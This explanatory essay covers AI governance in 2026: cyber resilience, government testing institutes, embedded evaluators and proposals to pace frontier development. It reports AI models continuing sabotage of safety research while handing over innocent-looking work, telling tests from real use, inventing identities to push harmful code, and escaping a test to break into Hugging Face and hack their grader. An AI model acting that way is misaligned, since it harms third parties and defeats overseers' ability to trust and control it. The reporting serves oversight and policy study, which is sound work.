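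If a criminal gang wants to lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom, police can help avoid the attack by arresting the gang, and AI companies can help by blocking its accounts. Patches and well-separated networks defend against the attack. If the gang still gets in, tested backups and staff who have practised working on paper limit the harm to patients. Almost all of Glasswing's work was defence. For a small hospital, though, backups and drills may be the best use of a short buffer, because they help whichever flaw the gang uses and don't depend on an overworked volunteer elsewhere to fix it.

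Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang would rather stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. They have proposed a *nonproliferation* strategy modelled on the control of nuclear weapons. Governments would track advanced chips, companies would secure the parameters of dangerous models, and safeguards would stop the models from helping attackers. Toner accepts that each measure may have a place but rejects the aim of maintaining nonproliferation indefinitely. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would begin by monitoring large enrichment plants and end up monitoring anyone with enough soil, and their controls would become both more invasive and less effective.

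In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a similar case for resilience. They think restrictions delay a capability's spread by at most a few months, because the techniques are widely known and open-weight models are close behind. Keeping a capability scarce for longer would mean restricting open-weight models, licensing releases and perhaps limiting who may use closed ones. They also fear such powers would outlast the danger. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later relented, and encryption now protects online banking.

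Kapoor and Narayanan call a government measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on expected harm, restricts people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. The June order against Anthropic meets the first two criteria, and arguably the third, since officials acted by letter. Kapoor and Narayanan do not object to every delay, and they accept that well-run testing before release could give defenders more time. They regard Glasswing as important but insufficient.

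Kapoor and Narayanan's favourite precedent is software that searches for flaws automatically. Such tools have outperformed people for years, anyone could download them, and they became a standard part of defence. This is good evidence that defenders can benefit from powerful search tools, but it is less reassuring about 2026, when finding flaws was no longer the hard part. Kapoor and Narayanan want more AI-assisted test attacks on schools, hospitals and power grids, and more rewards for people who report flaws. Both would uncover more problems, but would help only if somebody also paid for repairs. They admit that governments have invested too little in resilience, because it requires many agencies to cooperate and spend money, which is much harder than restricting one company.

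Their essay replies to Derek Thompson, an American journalist who agrees with them that AI is changing the labour market slowly but is much more worried about safety. They describe him as arguing that AI differs from earlier technologies because its capabilities emerge in ways that even its developers do not foresee. On this view, past patterns are a poor guide to the next danger, and the government may have to stop companies from selling products it considers too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that he does not say which restrictions he has in mind.

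Mythos Preview partly supports Thompson's view. It was well ahead of the trend, and the public learned what it could do only after Anthropic had trained it. A society that builds resilience against known threats can still be surprised. But the case for stopping a company from selling a model is weaker when others will soon offer something similar. Mythos shows that a restriction can give people months to adapt, which is consistent with Toner's view but of little help to anyone who needs years.

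Open-weight models are the hardest case for both sides. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That is about as long as a maintainer needs to patch one serious flaw. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing models reportedly did not cover open ones, according to TNW's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Yet Hugging Face used an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July. Defenders without approval from Anthropic or OpenAI may have no other strong tool, and a ban on open models would take them away from defenders first, since criminals can keep their copies.

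### When a buffer is not enough

Toner does not promise that her strategy will work. If AI advances very quickly, societies may face several new threats within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, and she doubts they would cope well. Someone might also discover a technique that makes already downloaded models much better at hacking. Then W would arrive almost at once, and no developer could delay it.

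The first of these problems is already visible in a mild form. Maintainers had patched only a fraction of the flaws Mythos Preview had found when stronger models appeared. In December two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network was small and nobody was watching it for intruders, so the test does not show that AI can reliably break into any well-defended company. But each new level of capability starts another buffer, and much of the work falls on people who have not finished the work from the last one.

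Toner also limits her argument to misuse by people. She is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. A buffer makes people safer when the danger comes from a model being widely available. That assumption failed in July, when OpenAI's models, the more capable of which had not been released, broke into Hugging Face during a test. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had reached real organisations during badly configured security tests. Delaying a public release would not have protected any of those organisations.

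## Public testing bodies: building expertise inside government

Even if a government can't slow AI down, it can try to learn about it faster. In November 2023 Britain and the United States each set up a public body to test frontier models, and in 2024 the European Commission created a unit to do similar work under the AI Act. If these bodies succeed, officials will know what a model can do before its public release, and developers won't have to wait years for government to catch up.

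### Three bodies compared

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. AISI reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of public supercomputers. Its director, Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had tested more than 30 leading models. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, nearly two years' funding at the current rate, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

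The Biden administration founded the American body, part of the Commerce Department, as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus more on AI's commercial potential, as Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Department of Commerce. The body is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

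The Commission's AI safety unit is less than half the size of AISI, but it has far more legal authority behind it. Under the AI Act, regulators can demand information from a company, appoint outside experts to evaluate its model and order fixes. As a last resort, they can block the model across Europe, The Indian Express reported.

| | Britain: AISI | United States: CAISSI | European Commission: AI safety unit |
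|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023 | November 2023 | 2024 |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | No figure | About 40 |
| Yearly budget | £66 million | $10 million | No figure |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Commission can demand information and evaluate models |
| Power over releases | None | None | Commission can order fixes or block a model |
| What it publishes | Test results, a report on trends, free testing software | Has stopped publishing its test reports | Guidance for companies |

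Britain has hired experts but given them no powers, and the Commission has about 40 people to help it use the powers it has. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, has the weakest arrangement. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that CAISI had no permanent leader. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

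Kornbluh contrasts the centre's $10 million with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs. The comparison exaggerates the shortfall, since there are thousands of drugs and only a few dozen frontier models. But the trial that measured how much AI helped 153 novices in a laboratory cost $1.9 million. If the centre paid for one such trial a year, it would spend almost a fifth of its budget on one question in one field.

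CAISSI also has competing duties. It is supposed to evaluate models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It is also supposed to be the industry's main contact in government and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. An official who finds a serious fault in an American model therefore works for an organisation that has to promote American models overseas.

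### How Britain tested Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's work on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected defenders in April 2026, shows what a government test involves. The test begins with access, which Anthropic grants voluntarily. In 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, versions it did not offer the public, and internal information about its safeguards, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The researchers had also tried to get past early versions of those safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response.

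The AI Security Institute (AISI) had published its main results on Mythos Preview by 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is the "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden data. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level exercises. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them.

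These exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real intruder has to combine many. AISI had therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker needs 32 steps to go from exploring the network to controlling all of it, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second network that included industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the test revealed little about its ability to attack such equipment.

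AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company, because the simulated networks had no security staff monitoring them and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

The result also depended on how much AISI spent. It limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The model was still improving when it reached the limit, so an attacker with more money might get further. In July AISI warned that cheap tests could understate the risk and that the most informative ones might be expensive, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The results of a testing body with a small budget will therefore tend to make models look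 safer than they are.

The AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* tested how pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and three other Claude models behaved in the role of a research assistant inside an AI company, across 297 scenarios. None of the models sabotaged the research unprompted. The researchers then started models partway through tasks in which an AI system had already begun to sabotage the work. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but handed over work that looked innocent.

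These scenarios were artificial, and a model might rarely take over a half-finished act of sabotage in real use. The researchers also found that every model could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked to. The models may have behaved well partly because they recognised a test, which makes the first result less reassuring.

AISI had no power to stop Anthropic from releasing the model. Anthropic had already decided not to offer it to the public, so the test was mainly useful as an independent check. Many researchers had dismissed OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 as publicity, and anyone who suspected the same of Anthropic could now read a second opinion from a body with no product to sell. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that AISI's analysis supported Anthropic's claims about the model's ability to find flaws (Willison, 2026).

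### Tests that models soon pass

AISI's first results were out of date within about a month. In *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Shah (2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in May, took over The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and the industrial network in three. A hospital or bank that had relied on the April report would have underestimated this newer version, which had the same name.

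The institute's forecasts also fell behind. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported.

AISI responded with a harder test. Its staff spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network. In results published this December, two OpenAI models broke into it the first time AISI used it, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Even a well-funded body that only tests AI can fall behind, so a regulator with other duties is unlikely to keep up by itself.

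Testing an AI agent is harder than checking answers because testers also have to examine the steps the agent took. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. An agent asked to book a flight might make a huge mistake along the way but still book the right one, and so pass an older kind of test. The mistake would show up only in the full record of its steps.

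Testers can also put other people at risk. In the summer of 2026, AISI gave agents access to the internet during cyber tests and switched off the developers' safeguards. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions in ten of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of them. In one case an agent made up identities to persuade the maintainer of a genuine open-source project to accept harmful code. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm, Ticong reported. Anthropic said that failures in both the security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed, and it paused some outside cyber evaluations.

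AISI made this embarrassing incident public itself, which is a point in favour of public testers. But the incident also makes it less safe to assume that expert staff will know how to contain a model whose abilities they are still trying to measure.

### Access that others can withdraw

A few weeks later Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first letting AISI test it. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Similar American organisations did get access, and British officials worried that American companies were becoming more protectionist.

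Anthropic did not explain its decision at the time, and there is no evidence that it was responding to AISI's report on Mythos 5. But when a testing body depends on a company's goodwill, its staff have to wonder whether an unwelcome finding will lose them access to the next model. This could make them more cautious about what they publish, even if no company threatens them.

Later in September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. It reversed the request after 17 days, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) described the reversal as a softer stance on international safety work. A 17-day delay can use up nearly all the time testers have before a release. SecureBio, for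 example, had only 18 days between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report.

British legislators could give AISI a legal right to test models before companies sell them in Britain. That might work for companies that want British customers, but it would not help much with a model that a company keeps for its own staff in California. It could also make developers less willing to share the early versions and internal details they now provide voluntarily. Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead propose that AISI rely less on privileged access, by helping British testing firms grow and by researching ways to verify what AI developers and agents do. AISI's free testing software, Inspect, already saves other countries' institutes from building their own.

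Money and careers also connect testers to the companies. AISI's leaders include people who ran teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it has research partnerships with several developers. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, a separate body, will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in free use of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. People who understand frontier models are hard to find elsewhere, so testing bodies need some closeness to the companies to get expertise. AISI's published findings about Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 suggest that it has stayed willing to criticise its partners, but outsiders cannot see which findings it chose not to publish.

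### Evaluators inside the companies

An *embedded evaluator* is an independent tester who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. The idea comes largely from banking. Federal examiners have long worked full-time at the largest American banks, where they are entitled by law to read internal records and question staff as problems develop. Their agencies can order a bank to change its practices.

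Long contact can also make examiners too sympathetic to the companies they examine. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. He reported in 2009 that its staff had deferred to the banks too much. Supervisors can reduce this risk by moving examiners between banks, but each time examiners move, they lose some of the detailed knowledge that made them useful.

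In September 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, committed to admitting embedded evaluators, around the time Anthropic's chief executive proposed pacing AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz called the commitment excellent, but after Anthropic's follow-up essay in November he wrote that neither company had given evaluators fully employee-like access. Both had let evaluators in, but protecting trade secrets made full access expensive and inconvenient.

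The companies have some reason to worry that an evaluator who sees how Anthropic trains its models could later work at OpenAI, or mention something to a colleague who does. But evaluators may need this information, because tests of a finished model cannot show whether engineers ignored a warning during training or how much of the research AI is now doing. According to Kornbluh, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. Much of the evidence for a claim like that is in a company's internal records.

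One compromise is to let outsiders judge what a company keeps secret. Anthropic blacked out some text in its published risk report on Mythos Preview, but planned to show it to some external reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were justified. This gives readers a little more reason to trust the public version. However, Anthropic still chose which reviewers would see the text, and they could not force it to publish a passage.

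Embedded evaluators face a similar problem when they publish. OpenAI's agreements with its GPT-2 partners let the company block their papers on safety grounds. An evaluator with much deeper access would see more that could help a competitor or a criminal, so a company would have stronger grounds for demanding such a veto. A fairer arrangement might let the company remove technical details but not the evaluator's overall conclusion about whether the model is safe.

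The greatest difference from banking is that AI companies can limit evaluators' access or end the arrangement, so the evaluators are closer to consultants than to bank examiners. Senator Kelly's framework would put independent examiners inside AI companies by law. Kornbluh writes that an expert report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom of California proposes that state-licensed auditors oversee the largest developers continuously. Either plan would give evaluators a right to be there, but someone would still have to decide who pays them and how long they stay at one company.

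### Reaching ordinary agencies

AISI's technical staff are a tiny part of the British government. Officials who run schools, hospitals or benefit offices make most of the government's decisions about AI, and few of them read reports on simulated cyberattacks.

Hiring more specialists is the obvious remedy, though pay is an obstacle. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has recruited strong technical staff despite paying less than the private sector. Its recruits get large amounts of computing power, early access to leading models and a chance to influence the government. A local authority offers none of these, so it would probably have to compete on salary. If access to unreleased models helps attract people to AISI, losing that access would also make hiring harder there.

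Governments can borrow experts as well as hire them. In its July annual report, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or DSIT (2026), described a new team for recruiting AI talent and an exchange programme that brought outside specialists into the department. Advisory panels are even cheaper, and AISI's advisory board includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. But panel members usually have other jobs, so they can advise on a difficult question but cannot work alongside an official who is choosing software for a hospital.

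Officials also learn by using AI. In a civil service survey, 57% of DSIT's staff said that AI tools saved them at least an hour a week, against a service-wide benchmark of 27%. These figures are self-reported, but the difference suggests that experience with AI was concentrated in the department that already knew most about it.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham then dissolved that department in August and divided its work among others, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, which also houses a new AI Taskforce. Jade Leung, who was the institute's technology chief, became its vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser in September. AISI's directors can write to the prime minister directly, as they did at the end of November. The move probably brings AISI's findings to senior ministers faster, but critics feared that the department's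 other work on AI would slow down while staff adapted.

The United States has a similar imbalance. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) found that the Department of Defense accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI. Vaintrob attributed the imbalance to scarce technical staff, complicated purchasing rules and old computer systems. Officials also had little reason to experiment, because they risked blame if a new tool failed and gained little if it worked.

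Vaintrob also worries that an agency that avoids AI for years may adopt it in a hurry after a crisis, when it has no experienced staff and no time for testing. It may then have to trust whichever company supplies the software, even one it is supposed to oversee. To prevent this, she recommends that governments raise technical salaries, speed up security clearances and let one agency reuse another's approval of a product. She also suggests preparing emergency teams of AI experts whom agencies could borrow at short notice.

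These measures would shorten the time an agency needs to learn and to buy. But Vaintrob acknowledges that officials who get used to AI may stop noticing its dangers, or automate more than they can supervise. Her figures date from early 2025, before many agencies had tried AI agents, so the size of the gap may have changed. The reasons she gives for it mostly predate AI and are likely to last.

A public body can sometimes learn a lot about AI systems using skills it already has. In November, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on an undercover test of four leading chatbots. Kornbluh writes that investigators posing as would-be attackers got each chatbot to produce workable plans for a bombing and an attack on the power grid in under 12 hours. The test relied more on experience with undercover investigations, which auditors have run for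 decades, than on knowledge of how language models work.

Agencies can also learn about AI by using it every day. HM Treasury reports that AI helps clinicians in the National Health Service analyse over 210,000 chest X-rays a month, about a third of the total, and credits the software with cutting the average wait for a follow-up scan from 6.3 to 5.6 days. These figures come from a government announcement promoting AI, and other changes in hospitals may have helped shorten the wait. Staff who use such a tool learn where it fails on their own patients, which no central institute could tell them. They learn much less about a general-purpose model that can also write computer code or give legal advice.

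### Better analysis and better decisions

More expertise would not necessarily improve government decisions. Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, has argued that AI could greatly improve the work of bureaucracies, which he describes as perceiving, reasoning, deciding and remembering on a large scale. It could also make their reasoning easier for outsiders to examine. The economist James Broughel replied in August 2026 that agencies' main problem is often their incentives, which better information does not change.

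*A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (Broughel, 2026) illustrates this with the way American agencies write regulations. An agency publishes a proposed rule and invites comments. If it doesn't respond to the significant ones, a court may strike the rule down. A detailed comment used to take expertise and often a lawyer's time, so its quality was a rough sign that the sender knew the subject and had something at stake. Now anyone can produce an expert-sounding comment with AI. If officials can no longer tell which comments come from experts, they may discount them all, and the experts will stop writing.

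Fake comments were a problem even before modern chatbots. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fabricated. Broughel's deeper objection is that an agency's published reasons may not be the ones it acted on. Officials who have already made up their minds could use AI to write longer and more convincing justifications, making the public record look better without changing their decisions.

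Caputo accepts that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he thinks advanced AI might help create those incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to check agencies' decisions. For example, a journalist could ask a model to compare a thousand-page justification with the evidence the agency had received. This would expose weak arguments, but it wouldn't reveal reasons that officials never wrote down.

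The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules and the stalled bills in Congress mostly support Broughel, because politics explains both better than a lack of analysis does. Caputo's remedy also depends on agencies publishing their analysis, which the American testing centre has stopped doing. After the Associated Press reported that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, critics feared that officials might alter or suppress the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

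AISI's work has most clearly changed decisions inside AI companies. It found dozens of weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, and Anthropic used findings from government testers to improve its defences. The companies had the authority to fix those faults and good commercial reasons to do so. If the tests had convinced a British minister that Anthropic should not release a model, the minister could have asked the company to wait or asked Parliament for a new law.

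## Slowing development: from the 2023 pause letter to the 2026 pacing proposals

If governments can't learn about AI quickly enough, developers could build it more slowly. Molecular biologists tried something similar in July 1974, when Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA. This technique combines genetic material from different organisms, and the group feared that altered bacteria might spread toxins, resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. Scientists appear to have complied.

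The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with safeguards that matched its risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists would keep deferring the most dangerous ones. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into rules for the research it funded. But nearly everyone at Asilomar was a scientist, apart from a few lawyers and some journalists, and the organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and to lift it.

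### The 2023 letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories wanted all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a public pause that outsiders could verify and that included every key developer. They called on governments to impose a pause if the companies did not quickly agree to one.

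The signatories argued that developers were racing to build systems that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control, and that unelected technology executives should not decide whether to take such risks. They wanted developers and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit, while policymakers worked on regulators, liability law and funding for safety research. OpenAI had said a month earlier, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, that leading developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased their computing power, and the signatories replied that this point had come.

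More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but no leading developer paused, and Musk founded his own AI company that year. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* recalls that many industry leaders disagreed with the request. The pause would also have been hard to enforce. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it, so outsiders could not have told which new systems were more powerful than GPT-4.

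Later proposals tied a pause to test results instead of a date. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops some of its research. Other developers are told and stop related work too, and everyone resumes only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. This avoids stopping work on models that pose no danger, but it relies on tests, and models have since become better at recognising when they are being tested.

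### Why Amodei changed his mind

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought the 2023 request for a pause made little sense. On 12 September 2026 he called for a slowdown himself, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that developers in 2023 would have had little use for extra time. Their models could not act coherently as agents and had little ability to deceive or hack, so studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

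That is a reasonable argument about safety research, but it leaves out other institutions. In March 2023, New York's schools were still blocking ChatGPT, and European legislators had not settled how to treat general-purpose models. A pause would have left ChatGPT and GPT-4 in use but given both groups six months without a new, stronger model.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

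Outside evidence for this came two months later, when METR used Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff to estimate that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, reports that METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. After seeing the estimate, all of the forecasters thought that AI would probably be able to replace a company's human AI researchers at some point in 2027. Before that, even the one who expected the fastest progress had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

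Amodei's second reason was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Amodei pointed out that nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, which were unrelated to their task. The agents also tried to hack the system that graded their work, and individual agents acted to their own detriment to help the group succeed.

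Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei thought a more capable group of agents with similar faults could cause a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the internet through a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is his untested judgement. The incident is stronger evidence for his narrower point that a company can lose control of its agents before it releases them. Anthropic and other companies had had similar but milder incidents.

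In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies used the *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but argued that society might need "the option to buy time" and that competition prevented any company or country from slowing down alone.

### The three-step plan

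Amodei described *pacing* as building AI slowly enough that companies have time to make their models safe and outside evaluators have time to confirm that they are safe. Training would continue under his plan, which has three steps that developers and governments need not complete in order.

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who check that it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
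2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks. They would need government help, because competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China, and find ways to verify it.

He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time well. They could learn a great deal about how AI systems fail by studying current models, which was not true of the models of 2023. He also said that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that slower progress would give the public more time to deliberate.

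AI experiments and institutional adaptation may need different amounts of time. A year is long enough for many experiments, but the EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act, and American school districts were still training teachers more than three years after ChatGPT appeared.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Musk all supported the proposal to some extent. Musk's statement of support was three words long (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Altman saw no need to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law before starting. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI had already paused training on GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

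### What Anthropic did in November

Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November. It contained two commitments by Anthropic and a proposal for a law.

| Measure | Who it would bind | Length | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in pretraining the next model | Anthropic | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller-scale research |
| Wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | Anthropic, as an experiment | 14 days | Research with older models; safety and security work with the new one |
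| The same kind of wait, by law | All frontier companies | 60 to 90 days at first; an agency could extend it | Research with older models |

*Pretraining* is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns most of its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety was unsatisfactory by January.

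UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic was using the time for security, monitoring and related work. Dozens of engineers had moved to this work from improving capabilities, and more than 100 other employees were following. The company had fixed over 18,000 internal security flaws and was training sensitive models on isolated computers, which makes the models harder to steal.

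Amodei wanted Congress to pass five measures: the legal wait, risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and a government power to block dangerous models, including those a company uses only internally. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence.

### How a waiting period works

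A waiting period slows development because a company cannot immediately use its best model to help build the next one. It can still use the previous model, so a 60-day wait delays the next model by less than 60 days.

Suppose a new model takes 180 days to build with the help of today's AI. Each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before, and work on the next model starts as soon as the last one is finished. If researchers can use the new model immediately, the next one takes 180 ÷ 1.5 = 120 days. If they have to wait 60 days to use it, they work at the old speed for those 60 days. The remaining work would take 120 days at the old speed, but takes 80 with the new model. The total is 140 days, so the wait adds 20 days.

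If the wait lasts *w* days and the new model makes research *s* times as fast, the delay is

w × (1 − 1/s).

This holds if the old model could not finish the job before the wait ended. The table shows the gaps between successive models under the same assumptions.

| | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gap | 120 days | 125 days | 140 days | 150 days |
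| Second gap | 80 days | 85 days | 100 days | 110 days |
| Third gap | 53 days | 58 days | 73 days | 80 days |

A 60-day wait adds 20 days each time, which is a sixth of the first gap but more than a third of the last. A waiting period therefore has more effect as AI speeds up research, which is when Amodei most wants a limit. He compared it to the control rods that keep a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away.

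The example leaves out a lot. Better AI may not shorten training runs, for instance, and a company could avoid part of the wait by releasing many small improvements, none of which counted as a new frontier model.

The AI Futures Project has a more detailed model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait rest on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

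Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are longer than the waits because the waits add up over several generations. The 126-day delay is about a third of a year, less than the one or two years Amodei had hoped for.

### Why a six-week delay may gain only three days

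The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the length of the delay. The forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the postponement.

The estimate is so small because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can still run smaller experiments, improve their existing models and use them to look for better training methods. When pretraining starts in January, the new model can benefit from what they learned in the meantime, so it may be better than the one they would have begun training in November. Amodei acknowledged that this research would make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all of it.

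He also called the six weeks "substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right even if the forecasters are too. A company that launches its next product six weeks late may lose customers to a rival, while researchers across the industry reach a dangerous capability on almost the same date as before. If the purpose is to give hospitals or regulators more time, the date of that capability matters more than the launch date, so the delay hardly lengthens what Toner calls the adaptation buffer.

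Still, the delay could make Anthropic's next model safer. Engineers who have six weeks to fix security flaws may prevent someone from stealing the model even if similar capabilities appear elsewhere on schedule.

### Longer pauses and proposed bans

Lifland and his colleagues want a much longer slowdown. They doubt that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to build a safe superintelligence, and prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to go ahead, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

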